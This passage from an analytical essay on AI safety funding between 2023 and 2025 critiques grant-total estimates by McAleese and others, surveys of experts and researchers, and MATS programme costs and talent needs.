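| Donations to AI safety might grow by $20–100 million in 2024 | Forecast | Low to medium |

The authors trusted the numbers for the two funds in the middle rows but had little confidence that those numbers represented what mattered. Funders account for multi-year grants differently, for example, and past spending is a poor guide to future plans. The first two rows also cover causes other than AI safety, and some of the new bodies' money came from donors who already supported similar work.

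The only shortfall in the table is $2.7 million over six months. In August, the Long-Term Future Fund had calculated a gap of about $4 million at its higher threshold. The review doesn't give the threshold behind the newer figure, so the drop could reflect new donations or a different threshold. Zhang separately estimated that the tier of work the fund had priced at $5 million per six months could now absorb $6–9 million, largely because projects without other funders were applying to the fund. One fund's gap can therefore widen when applicants move to it from elsewhere, even if the field's total need stays the same.

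The review's broader claim about gaps is less well supported. Its authors had no precise definition of a funding gap in mind. They meant that more projects above various grantmakers' bars might be going unfunded, but they didn't say what those bars were. They cited Wentworth's post, the Long-Term Future Fund's appeal and the number of Lightspeed applications as signs of a shortage. Wentworth had based his view partly on what he had heard about those same two funders, so the three signs are weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. The review also noted that the application numbers alone did not prove a gap.

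Skoglund and Jona also examined McAleese's forecast that major funders connected with effective altruism would spend about 30% less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. He had expected $50 million from Open Philanthropy. They counted about $36 million in its public grants from January to July, which suggested a total closer to $60 million for the year, excluding its separate field-building programme. They still thought the major funders' spending would probably fall, but by less than McAleese had forecast.

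The authors also gave reasons why the field might need more money than before. By rough estimates, it had grown from 20 technical researchers at the end of 2016 to 300 in 2022. Funders had a clearer idea of what to support, such as tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models. New laws and summits also offered chances to influence policy.

The authors suggested that 2023 might be a particularly good year to donate, because new donors could soon close the gap. They called this speculative and listed reasons to wait, including that better opportunities might appear once researchers knew more about what worked.

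### The poll of AI safety experts

The same year, Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed AI safety experts for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of effective altruist organisations. They invited 54 people from organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and Redwood Research, and 19 replied. Eight worked only on governance, eight only on technical research, and three on both. The organisers warned that the answers represented experts whom experienced staff at the Centre knew well, and that respondents had filled in the survey quickly.

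The first part covered what talent AI safety was most short of. Respondents rated groups of people by whether they wanted more or less outreach to them, and the organisers asked them to choose "much more" for no more than four. This limit required some trade-offs between groups, but none between people and money. Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising machine-learning PhD students. Governance specialists put current policymakers second. In written answers, many respondents asked for senior people with recognised expertise.

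The survey's closest question to funding was what share of effective altruism's resources, meaning both talent and money, should go to AI safety over the next one to two years. Respondents had to assume that the current share was 30%, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 100%. One suggested 25% because they found the field's latest uses of resources unexciting, and a few others were unsure that additional spending would do more good in AI safety than elsewhere. The organisers also asked whether to spend quickly or keep resources for later. About eight respondents favoured a steady pace because they expected opportunities to remain good for five to ten years, while four or five saw the next one to two years as especially important.

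Answers to an open-ended question about what was going badly included unhelpful research, slow progress on testing models and "too much funding". The organisers did not report how many people complained about funding, so it could have been only one. They also did not report what the complaint meant or ask other respondents whether they agreed.

That complaint appears to contradict Wentworth mostly because the poll and the reviews addressed different questions. Wentworth and the Long-Term Future Fund described whether grantmakers could pay for the applications they liked. Justen and colleagues asked which people the field should try to attract, not whether grants were short. The surplus Hobbhahn described consisted largely of people who needed a job and some mentoring, whereas the poll's respondents wanted security experts, policymakers and senior researchers. A commenter from FAR AI reported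 shortages of both money and people. The commenter said FAR could definitely use more funding but would still rather hire a suitable person than have that person earn money and donate it, though the choice had become much closer.

The remaining disagreement was about the value of additional work. Respondents who doubted that extra spending was effective could accept that the Long-Term Future Fund was $2.7 million short by its own standard for grants and still think that standard too low. The shortages of money and experienced people could also cause each other. Open Philanthropy needed experienced people to evaluate grants, and each hire could release money for projects that had seemed to lack a donor.

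## Adding up the grants, 2023 to 2025

More than two dozen forum posts and comments written between November 2024 and June 2026 link to Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. McAleese published it in July 2023, updated it with 2023 data on 2 January 2024, and added 2024 data in January 2025. To help people who hoped to work on AI safety find funding, he described the funders and estimated how much they spent. He didn't estimate the cost of all the work that deserved funding, so his figures don't measure a shortfall.

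McAleese defined AI safety as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, including existential risks. He left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. One reader objected that some of this work, for example on political deepfakes or autonomous weapons, might help prevent a catastrophe by reducing the chance of war or social collapse. McAleese replied that near-term problems are more visible and therefore probably less neglected. That is a reason to give those problems lower priority, but it doesn't determine which grants belong in the total.

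In practice, he counted grants for more than research. His examples of AI safety grants include ones to a training programme and the Center for the Governance of AI, and a $5 million FTX Future Fund grant to Ought for building Elicit, an AI research assistant. The Elicit grant is about 16% of the $32 million he attributes to the FTX fund.

### The annual totals

McAleese took most of his figures from the funders' public grant databases. He counted the FTX fund's grants only up to 1 August 2022, because recipients had to return many of the later payments in the bankruptcy. He estimated that about two-thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants in 2023 went to AI safety.

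| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | $46 million | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | $30 million | $13.2 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | none | none |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million | $4.3 million | $4 million |
| Total | $117 million | $80.3 million | $80.8 million |

The total fell by 31% in 2023. By McAleese's January count, Open Philanthropy gave $46 million that year, well below the roughly $60 million Skoglund and Jona had projected. However, some grants from late 2023 may not yet have appeared in the database.

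All three editions report an average increase of about $13 million a year. That figure fits the period up to 2022 well, but the three remaining funders together gave $85 million in 2022, $80 million in 2023 and $81 million in 2024. The January 2025 update extended the chart but left most of the text unchanged, so a figure quoted from the text may date from 2023.

The chart also has a category for other donors, which includes cryptocurrency gifts of about $15 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute. McAleese left out a $665 million cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021, which is larger than all the grants he counted from 2014 to 2022 combined. The omission makes sense in a series about spending, since the institute could take many years to spend the money, but it means the chart shows little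 of what the field held in reserve.

Grants for training are easy to miss because some come from outside a funder's AI programme. In 2023 the research training programme MATS was a collaboration with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, called SERI MATS. Open Philanthropy awarded $1,240,840 for the summer cohort from its capacity-building programme, which builds the community of people who work on catastrophic risks, and another $428,942 from its programme on risks from advanced AI. An analyst who counted only the AI programme would miss about three-quarters of the money. The next year's $2,381,609 grant, described in *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, also came under capacity building.

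### Money that passes through two funders

McAleese left Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund out of Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting them twice. In 2023 the fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and spent about $4.3 million on AI safety. Adding the two figures would give about $7.4 million, although the fund's AI safety grantees received only about $4.3 million.

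Other transfers may be counted twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also given to the Long-Term Future Fund, and McAleese doesn't mention removing those gifts. He lists $10 million a year for an AI safety programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of the $20 million total came from Open Philanthropy. He also adds about $1 million a year from members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. Giving What We Can recommends the Long-Term Future Fund, so some of its members' donations are probably already in the fund's total.

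These overlaps probably amount to a few million dollars a year, which matters little in a total of $80 million or more. They are hard to remove completely, and the 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that some money may appear in more than one of its rows. McAleese left out Longview Philanthropy partly because much of its funding seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. This avoids counting that money twice, but it also excludes whatever Longview's other donors gave.

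### Multi-year grants and the smoothed series

A few large grants can change a yearly total considerably. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average was $1.67 million.

Multi-year grants also make yearly totals a less accurate measure of spending. McAleese's example is a grant of about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the award to January 2021 and puts it at $11,955,246, after a revision in April 2024. If the centre spends $11 million evenly, the grant pays for $2.2 million of work a year from 2021 to 2025. The database records the full $11 million in 2021, so as a measure of spending, that year's total is $8.8 million too high and each of the next four is $2.2 million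 too low.

The effect was greater when the field was smaller. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes the centre's first grant, which was $5,555,550 over five years. A reader who checked McAleese's spreadsheet listed a total of $6.6 million for 2016, so this grant made up about 85% of the year's recorded funding. The reader's totals for 2017, 2018 and 2019 were $43.2 million, $4.3 million and $63.8 million. Funders probably awarded several years' money at once in 2017 and 2019, since AI safety organisations are unlikely to have cut their work by 90% in one year and expanded it fifteenfold in the next. The 2019 total is also well above 80,000 Hours' estimate of $40 million for that year.

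McAleese tried to even out these jumps with an exponential moving average, which combines each year's total with the previous smoothed figure:

S(t) = α × x(t) + (1 − α) × S(t − 1)

Here x(t) is the money recorded in year t, S(t) is the smoothed figure, and α is the weight on the newest year. A standard rule for averaging over roughly N years is α = 2/(N + 1), so a three-year average has an α of 0.5.

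The reader noticed that McAleese had weighted the current year at 0.33 and the past at 0.66, and took this for a two-year average with the weights reversed. McAleese replied that he had been using an α of 0.33, which corresponds to a five-year average under the rule. He changed α to 0.4, which corresponds to a four-year average.

With the reader's yearly totals, the smoothed figure for 2022 is $71 million if α is one-third, $79 million if it is 0.4, and $89 million if it is 0.5. The unsmoothed total was $119 million. Two smoothed figures based on the same grants could therefore differ by $18 million, with no visible reason if they are quoted without their α.

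Smoothing spreads a multi-year grant over later years, but unevenly. When α is 0.4, the $11 million grant adds $4.4 million to the smoothed figure for 2021 and $2.6 million for 2022, falling to $0.6 million by 2025. The formula treats a one-year grant the same way, so it counts 60% of the grant's value in years after the recipient has spent it. This makes the smoothed line lag behind actual spending when funding is growing. Dividing each grant evenly over its length would be more accurate, and Open Philanthropy states the length of both Berkeley grants.

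### Companies and universities

AI companies' spending on their own safety teams doesn't appear in grant databases. McAleese estimated it by multiplying the number of safety staff by their typical salary, then doubling the result to cover costs such as payroll taxes, health insurance, offices and computing. He based the doubling on the tax returns of two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent 1.6 times its wage bill in total, and Redwood Research, which spent 3.3 times.

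| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per person | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

He entered these inputs into Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool for calculating with uncertain numbers, and got a total of $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

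The range is wide mainly because the highest plausible count of safety staff at each company is three or four times the lowest. At the midpoints of the staff ranges, Anthropic accounts for about half the total, so a better count of its safety staff would improve the estimate most.

The combined range is narrower than the $12 million to $73 million you get by adding the four separate ranges. That is reasonable if the errors are independent, because an overestimate for one company will often offset an underestimate for another. But McAleese's idea of what counts as safety work affects all four headcounts. If it is too narrow, all four are too low and the errors add up. The true range is therefore probably wider than the stated one.

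The multiplier matters almost as much. Using the first nonprofit's ratio of 1.6 would reduce the central estimate to about $26 million, and using Redwood's would raise it to about $53 million. McAleese also applied his rule inconsistently, using $600,000 for Anthropic when twice its $360,000 salary is $720,000. Correcting this would add about $3 million at the midpoint of Anthropic's staff range. He considered the overall estimate conservative because companies such as OpenAI probably spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

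The company estimate also went out of date, because the January 2025 edition still has the staff numbers from July 2023, including a total of 164 employees at Anthropic. Between the first two editions, McAleese had raised his figure for Anthropic's venture funding from $1.5 billion to more than $7 billion. With that much new money, Anthropic had probably hired more safety researchers, so the $32 million is best read as an estimate for 2023.

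McAleese's range for universities is much wider, from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The lower bound includes only academics connected with effective altruism, while the upper bound adds research from outside the movement. Universities do a lot of work on making AI systems more transparent or robust, but little of it is explicitly about advanced AI. Gavin Leech had argued that even heavily discounted, this work would roughly equal effective altruism's whole contribution to AI safety.

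McAleese's best guess for universities was only about $1 million a year, because he wanted to count safety research paid for by funders outside effective altruism, and he believed that funders such as Open Philanthropy supported most of the academic groups he had listed. His guess is conservative. Adding the NSF programme's $10 million brought his 2023 estimate to $11 million. It is unclear how much of the UK government's £117 million (about $150 million) for doctoral training in AI to count, because it covers trustworthy AI along with health, agriculture and defence. Counting a tenth of it as AI safety would add $15 million, spread over several years.

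### Two totals for 2024

A commenter on LessWrong used the overview and a few other sources to forecast funding for 2024. The commenter first gave a total of $169 million, but another reader pointed out that the rows added up to $189 million. McAleese later examined the 2024 grants and got a total of $111.2 million.

| Source | Commenter's forecast ($ million) | McAleese's estimate ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
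| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 |
| Jaan Tallinn, or the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 20 | 13.2 |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 |
| AI companies' own safety work | 30 | not counted |
| UK government taskforce | 20 | not counted |
| NSF | 5 | 10 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | not counted | 9.9 |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by several AI companies | not counted | 3 |
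| Manifund, a crowdfunding platform | not counted | 1.5 |
| Other donors | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 189 | 111.2 |

Two rows that McAleese left out, the companies' internal work and the UK taskforce, account for $50 million of the $78 million difference. The commenter's figure for the taskforce was a guess, because the government had announced £100 million without making clear how many years it would cover. McAleese's total does include grants that AI companies such as OpenAI made to outside researchers, but not the salaries of their own safety researchers.

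Without those two rows, the forecast drops to $139 million, and the Future of Life Institute accounts for most of the remaining difference. The commenter assumed that the institute could raise $300 million from its cryptocurrency donation and would spend it evenly over ten years, or $30 million a year, but doubted that it would spend that much in 2024. McAleese based his $5 million figure, which he called uncertain, on the grant programmes the institute had announced, because it had not yet published a summary of its 2024 grants. The institute had previously contributed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, so a higher figure could also double-count money that appears elsewhere in the table.

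The $20 million forecast for Tallinn almost exactly matched the $19.86 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave across all causes in 2024. It looks less accurate because McAleese counted only the $13.2 million for AI safety. For Open Philanthropy, the commenter projected past giving forward and overestimated by $16.4 million.

The two also dealt with double counting in different ways. The commenter kept Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund in Open Philanthropy's total and counted only the fund's money from other donors. McAleese removed the gifts from Open Philanthropy's total and counted all of the fund's AI safety grants. Either method works, but taking Open Philanthropy's total from one table and the fund's from the other would count some money twice or leave it out. The fund's $4 million was less than McAleese had expected. It had planned to give $8.4 million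 across all causes in 2024, and it gave $5.4 million. The shortfall could be due to too few donations, too few good applications or too little staff time, and it's impossible to tell which from a spending total.

### Money, talent and leadership

McAleese also considered whether the field was short of money, talented people or leaders. He thought the answer depended partly on how talented someone had to be, since a higher standard leaves fewer suitable people and makes it easier to pay them all.

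He suggested asking whether the field would gain more from one more talented person or from that person's salary, for example $100,000. The salary is worth more if many talented people can't find paid work, because it could quickly fund one of them, but the person is worth more if talent is scarce, because the money might go unspent. His own rule is that an employee costs about twice their salary, so $200,000 would be a fairer comparison.

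McAleese concluded that shortages of money, skilled researchers and leaders all limited the field to some extent. More money can pay for training and higher salaries, and skilled researchers can attract donors by showing that progress is possible. Good leaders can start organisations that use both. He guessed that leaders and experienced researchers were particularly scarce. His main evidence was the SERI MATS programme, which had 460 applicants for summer 2023 and accepted about 60, so he didn't think talent was lacking. He also believed that the programme cost less than $1 million and that there was surely enough money for it. He therefore thought the limit was a shortage of people who could mentor participants or create a similar programme.

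The cost was higher than he thought. Open Philanthropy's grants for that cohort came to $1.67 million, or about $28,000 for each of the 60 participants. Stipends alone probably came to nearly $1 million. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* offered participants $12,000 for the following winter, or 400 hours at $30 an hour. The summer rate was $40, so 60 people working the same hours would have received $960,000.

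The number of applicants is weak evidence about talent, because it doesn't show how many of the 400 people turned away could have become good researchers. A low acceptance rate also doesn't show which resource was short. McAleese cites acceptance rates of 19% and 54% in two Long-Term Future Fund rounds from 2021, and about 4% at the FTX fund, which was not short of money at the time.

A lack of mentors doesn't easily explain why MATS grew by only three places between its summer 2023 and winter 2023-24 programmes. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports that 15 mentors supervised 60 participants, an average of four each. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports 20 mentors and 63 participants. At four participants each, the 20 mentors could have supervised 80 people, though some may have wanted smaller groups.

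While recruiting for that winter, MATS's own organisers described the programme as funding-constrained. They could pay for about 50 participants and 23 mentors, and wanted to add up to seven more mentors who were interested. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* records a further $2,641,368 from Open Philanthropy that November. The organisers were asking for donations, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage, but the interest from additional mentors is still evidence against McAleese's explanation.

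It also allows a rough estimate of a shortfall. Seven more mentors with three participants each would have added 21 places, costing nearly $600,000 at the summer's $28,000 per person. This is a funding gap only if those participants would have met a reasonable standard. McAleese's argument may be stronger for people able to start another programme like MATS, but the numbers of applicants and mentors at MATS can't show how many such people there were.

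## Surveys of grantmakers and researchers in 2024

In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, surveyed his readers about AI safety grants. He was making such grants and wanted to know how others valued different parts of the field. His unit of measurement was MATS, a training programme that had wanted money for extra mentors the year before. In *Open Thread 343* he invited readers with experience of, or just familiarity with, AI grantmaking, alignment or policy to fill in a 15-minute questionnaire. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024) reports 61 responses. Alexander discarded 11, mostly because the respondent had failed a comprehension question near the beginning. Some of the remaining 50 may never have made a grant, since familiarity was enough to take part.

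80,000 Hours had earlier asked leaders to value a hire in dollars, but a dollar matters less to someone who manages $100 million than to someone who manages $100,000. Alexander therefore asked respondents to compare everything with one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. If they thought a new AI journalist was worth two such researchers, they gave the journalist a score of 2. Respondents were to imagine a typical graduate, not the last person the programme had room for.

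The list of goods included $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer equated this to eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. Alexander rounded this to $100,000 and used it to convert the other answers into dollars, but he warned that the estimates ranged widely and that there were reasons not to trust the median.

With such a wide range, an average would have been even less useful, because the result depends on whether it is taken over prices or numbers of researchers. Suppose three people say the $1 million is worth 1, 8 and 100 researchers, respectively. Their prices per researcher are $1 million, $125,000 and $10,000, which average $378,000. But the average number of researchers is about 36, which implies a price of $28,000. The median is $125,000 either way, although the three people don't agree on it.

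### What the respondents valued

Readers compared the medians for different goods, and their comparisons imply the values below. The dollar figures use the unrounded $125,000.

| Good | Value in researchers | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI policy person | 0.7 | $88,000 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| Good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
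| Extraordinary AI policy person | 15 | $1.9 million |
| Big company's safety orientation, 5 points better | 20 | $2.5 million |
| US AI policy, 5 points better | 65 | $8.1 million |

One reader called the last figure implausibly low, given that the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. The reader thought the respondents greatly overrated the alignment community by comparison. Alexander mostly agreed, but argued that the best AI think tanks seemed influential and were asking for only $2–5 million, so a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to improve policy that much.

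The disagreement is partly about what a five-point improvement means. Alexander had defined it as moving the centre of the range of possible US policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile, as judged by the respondent. If the possible policies follow a bell curve, that is a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation. The value of the shift depends on how much better a respondent thinks the 55th percentile is than the 50th. Another reader saw little difference between them and would have chosen the 32.5 video explainers, which are equivalent by the survey's medians.

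The medians also imply that 93 typical policy people could improve US policy by five points. But no respondent had to make that comparison, because the survey asked about each good separately.

A reader who examined the raw data found that many early responses lacked answers to two questions, including the one about a big company's safety orientation. Alexander confirmed that he had added those questions partway through, so the gaps don't suggest that they were unusually hard, but their medians come from fewer people. With those two questions removed, the reader found that support for policy work and think tanks tended to go together, as did support for different kinds of outreach and for different kinds of technical work. This suggests that people answered thoughtfully, but as the reader noted, it doesn't suggest that their values were right.

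Alexander tried separating respondents with policy experience from those with technical experience, and giving more weight to those who were more experienced or whom he trusted more. Neither changed the results much. All the respondents came through the same blog, so reweighting them can't show how grantmakers who don't read it would have answered. Many respondents said they were very unsure or the questions were ambiguous, and Alexander recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point.

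### From an exchange rate to a funding gap

A commenter writing as a member of the MATS team said that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort, which puts that cost at $20,000 to $25,000. If respondents valued a researcher at $100,000 and MATS could produce one for a quarter of that, the programme would seem badly underfunded.

Another commenter replied that the survey question was about the median graduate, who is better than the last person admitted. The cost of a place also excludes earlier preparation, since most participants have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours reading about the subject or taken part in other programmes that someone had to pay for. This commenter thought MATS probably should get more money, but didn't think the survey showed it.

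The MATS commenter replied that they had offered the figure as a data point, not an argument, and that the drop in quality was too small to change it much. Mentors choose participants by their own criteria, and their first choices seldom overlap. An extra place can also let MATS add a mentor, whose first choice may be better than an existing mentor's fifth. The commenter guessed that if applicants did form a single ranking, the last one admitted might be worth less than 80% of a typical one, and the ratio would fall to three or four. They added that the sixth MATS cohort was the largest so far and, according to mentors, the most skilled.

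The point about mentors is good, but the sixth cohort is weaker evidence. If more good people applied that year, average quality could rise as the programme grew, even if the last person admitted was well below average. To find out what an extra place is worth, MATS would have to compare the people it could only just afford with the rest of their cohort. Others in the discussion disagreed about whether a larger programme would attract stronger applicants or put them off.

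The whole argument can be put into one ratio. Let V be the value of a typical new researcher and q the quality of the extra participant relative to a typical one. Let p be the chance that the place produces a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, c the cost of the place, and u what others spent on preparing the participant. The value per dollar is then

R = (V × q × p) / (c + u)

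The cost of a place is uncertain because MATS provides office space, housing, research coaching and seminars as well as a mentor, and an estimate may include some or all of these. In a later appeal for the summer 2025 programme, MATS's Ryan Kidd asked donors for $35,000 per participant. V is $100,000 in the table, and the values of p and u in the last row are invented.

| Assumptions | Value per dollar |
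|---|---|
| Place costs $22,500, extra participant is typical | 4.4 |
| Place costs $22,500, extra participant is worth 80% of a typical one | 3.6 |
| Place costs $35,000, extra participant is worth 80% of a typical one | 2.3 |
| As above, but half the places produce a new researcher and others have spent $5,000 | 1.0 |

The objection about quality therefore matters less than the price of a programme place or the chance that it changes someone's career. The survey's wording does not make clear what creating a researcher involves. One reader asked whether it meant bringing about a whole career of work, and the MATS commenter wondered whether it included all the earlier preparation or only the final training. Respondents who imagined a whole career would have been valuing much more than a few months in a programme.

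Comparing $100,000 with the price of a place is also odd. A smart grantmaker with $1 million could have paid for 40 MATS places at $25,000 each, yet the median respondent valued the $1 million at only eight researchers. Respondents may not have known what MATS cost, may have believed that 40 extra places would produce far fewer than 40 researchers, or may have thought that even smart grantmakers would overlook a good opportunity. Only the last explanation implies that MATS was underfunded, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

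The size of the gap depends on how many places MATS could add before quality fell below the bar, as well as on the value per dollar. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists two grants totalling $3,382,029 in June 2024, which would cover about 97 places at $35,000 per place. Kidd reported that donations through Manifund had paid for about 11 more, which would cost $385,000 at the same price. This is some evidence that MATS had room for more participants than its main funder was paying for.

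After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Alexander named MATS as one of five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. He presented the list as a quick proof of concept. $10 million would pay for about 286 MATS places at $35,000 each, several times the size of a cohort. But he claimed only that the extra money would do more good than harm. This is a much lower bar than doing as much good as the best alternative grant, so the $50 million total is not a funding gap by a large funder's standard.

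### AE Studio's surveys

AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists in early 2024, recruiting almost entirely through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers personality, moral values and politics as well as opinions about the field. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, then predicted how their community would rate them.

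AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible response and let the respondent choose among several organisations. To be eligible, alignment researchers had to be working on a grant at the time, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a specific cause. The donations totalled $10,280.

These choices were the closest the surveys came to asking about funding priorities, because respondents had to pick one organisation over another. Alignment researchers directed 93 donations, of which 37 went to AI Safety Camp, a low-cost research programme, and 26 to MATS. Effective altruists directed 164, but only 17 went to the Long-Term Future Fund, the only one of their recipients that mostly supports AI safety. GiveWell's top charities fund received the most from them, with 33 donations, followed by the Animal Welfare Fund with 32. This fits their ratings of AI risk, which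 averaged 3.84 out of 5, where 4 means "somewhat promising", although they expected the community to rate it at 4.43.

AE Studio noted that the causes with the most funding matched effective altruists' predictions better than their beliefs. It attributed this to large funders such as Open Philanthropy caring more about catastrophic risks than the wider movement did. If so, AI safety groups that lose a large funder can't assume that effective altruism's smaller donors will replace it. The donations are weak evidence on this point, because someone may choose differently with $40 of a company's money than with their own savings.

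Alignment researchers generally thought that current work was not on track to solve alignment before AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) and that it covered the range of plausible approaches poorly. Yet they were most enthusiastic about interpretability and testing models' capabilities, both of which were already popular, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. AE Studio concluded that the field should identify and pursue more neglected approaches.

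The results only partly support that conclusion. Researchers can agree that something is missing without agreeing on what it is, and they may reject each new idea. AE Studio specialised in neglected approaches and thought these would mostly fall under theory, the least popular category. The company argued that its respondents preferred interpretability and testing because progress there is easier to measure and brings more prestige. That may be true, but the ratings would look the same if respondents had judged those areas more useful.

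AE Studio also invited respondents to write about what the field neglected and why. Because its staff had strong views, they had a language model summarise the answers, then picked out the points they considered most important. These included calls to involve cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists, and complaints that a few influential thinkers had too much sway over a small community. More than 55% of alignment researchers agreed to some extent that the field should be more multidisciplinary.

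These opinions don't show whether funders rejected good proposals for neglected approaches or received few. One reader, commenting for MATS, said funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new approaches. Whether these approaches have a funding gap therefore depends on whether that bar is too high, which a poll about promising topics can't determine.

### Whether the sample was representative

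One reader abandoned AE Studio's alignment survey because it was long and full of compulsory questions that seemed uninteresting. The reader expected the people who finished it to be junior, less involved in the field, and often without full-time jobs in it. The reader also thought many established researchers would not bother with a survey from a little-known company.

AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample were receiving some funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Eighteen percent said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. The respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and about 20 other organisations. AE Studio also argued that the survey was worth a busy person's time because it paid $40 to charity for 15 minutes, equivalent to $160 an hour.

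These figures make it unlikely that most of the sample were newcomers, but they don't fully answer the objection. An organisation appears on the list if a single employee replied, so 24 names could represent as few as 24 people. Someone who leads a two-person project also counts as a leader.

The recruitment message was also broad. In *Survey for alignment researchers!*, AE Studio was asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course or joined a training programme counted as an alignment researcher, and it encouraged anyone associated with alignment to take part. One respondent, who had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, doubted that they qualified but was strongly motivated by the $40 because the camp's funding was uncertain. Only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, so their involvement can't explain most of the camp's 37 donations.

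The mix of respondents affected some results. About 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. AE Studio said its main findings held when it filtered the sample in different ways, and it released the data so others could check them.

AE Studio cited the 80% of respondents with funding as evidence that it had reached the right people, which is reasonable for a survey of the field's opinions. But a sample of established researchers isn't necessarily better for measuring a funding gap. Only about 25 respondents were without funding, and some of them may have had savings or a job elsewhere, or may not have wanted a grant. The sample also has survivorship bias, because it excludes people who had already left the field, and the donation rule gave people without a grant less reason to answer.

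The remaining 20% could also be far from the true share of researchers without funding, because funded and unfunded people may have replied at different rates. If a third of the funded researchers and an eighth of the unfunded ones replied, the survey would show 20% without funding when the true share was 40%. The 20% also leaves out unfunded work by people who have some funding, such as a researcher whose grant covers a salary but not an assistant or computing.

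### What employers told MATS

MATS interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024 to decide which kinds of researchers to train. They included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, and all spoke anonymously for 30 minutes to two hours. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) combines their answers into general impressions and doesn't count how many people held each view.

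The report divides researchers into three types. "Connectors" develop original ideas that link theory with experiments. "Iterators" are strong experimenters who can test one idea after another. "Amplifiers" know enough about the research to be useful but are especially good at managing people and projects.

| Employer | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
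| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |

The report discusses money most directly in its account of the smallest organisations. They seldom needed amplifiers, partly because their founders usually had the necessary skills and partly because the organisations were generally "funding-constrained". Organisations began to need managers at around 20 staff. Large companies' safety teams had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to run them. The report does not mention a lack of money as a limit for those teams.

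In the discussion of *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, one of its authors wrote that many interviewees had said, roughly, that they wanted 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. The author thought each research programme could probably absorb more than 100 iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. The author estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators and is worth two and a half to five employees, provided the organisation can then hire them.

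Hiring the 61 or 62 people on that wish list would cost roughly $6–19 million a year, based on the $100,000 to $300,000 a year that Hobbhahn had suggested for each member of a new organisation. An organisation that lacks managers can't use most of that money yet. Once it finds them, a lack of money may limit hiring, although the interviews don't show whether funders would think all those hires worth the cost.

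An employee of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the report understated the need for managers even at large companies. The team regarded a manager as its most important hire and expected a lack of management to limit its growth. The MATS author saw no conflict, since companies need fewer managers than iterators and often promote managers from within.

Another commenter thought MATS's decision to ask only existing organisations was a serious limitation. Most small organisations form around a founder's idea, so they have little use for someone else with a big idea, even someone who would make a good founder. MATS said it had deliberately avoided saying much about the talent needed for new organisations. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to the value of funding new organisations, which Hobbhahn had argued for the year before.

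MATS was also asking for donations when it published the report, and it trains the iterators that employers said they wanted. The finding that the field had too many inexperienced connectors was less favorable to MATS, because many of its applicants were of that type. MATS described the results of a later round of interviews as a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study", and that description also fits the 2024 report.

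### Where an unfunded project would appear

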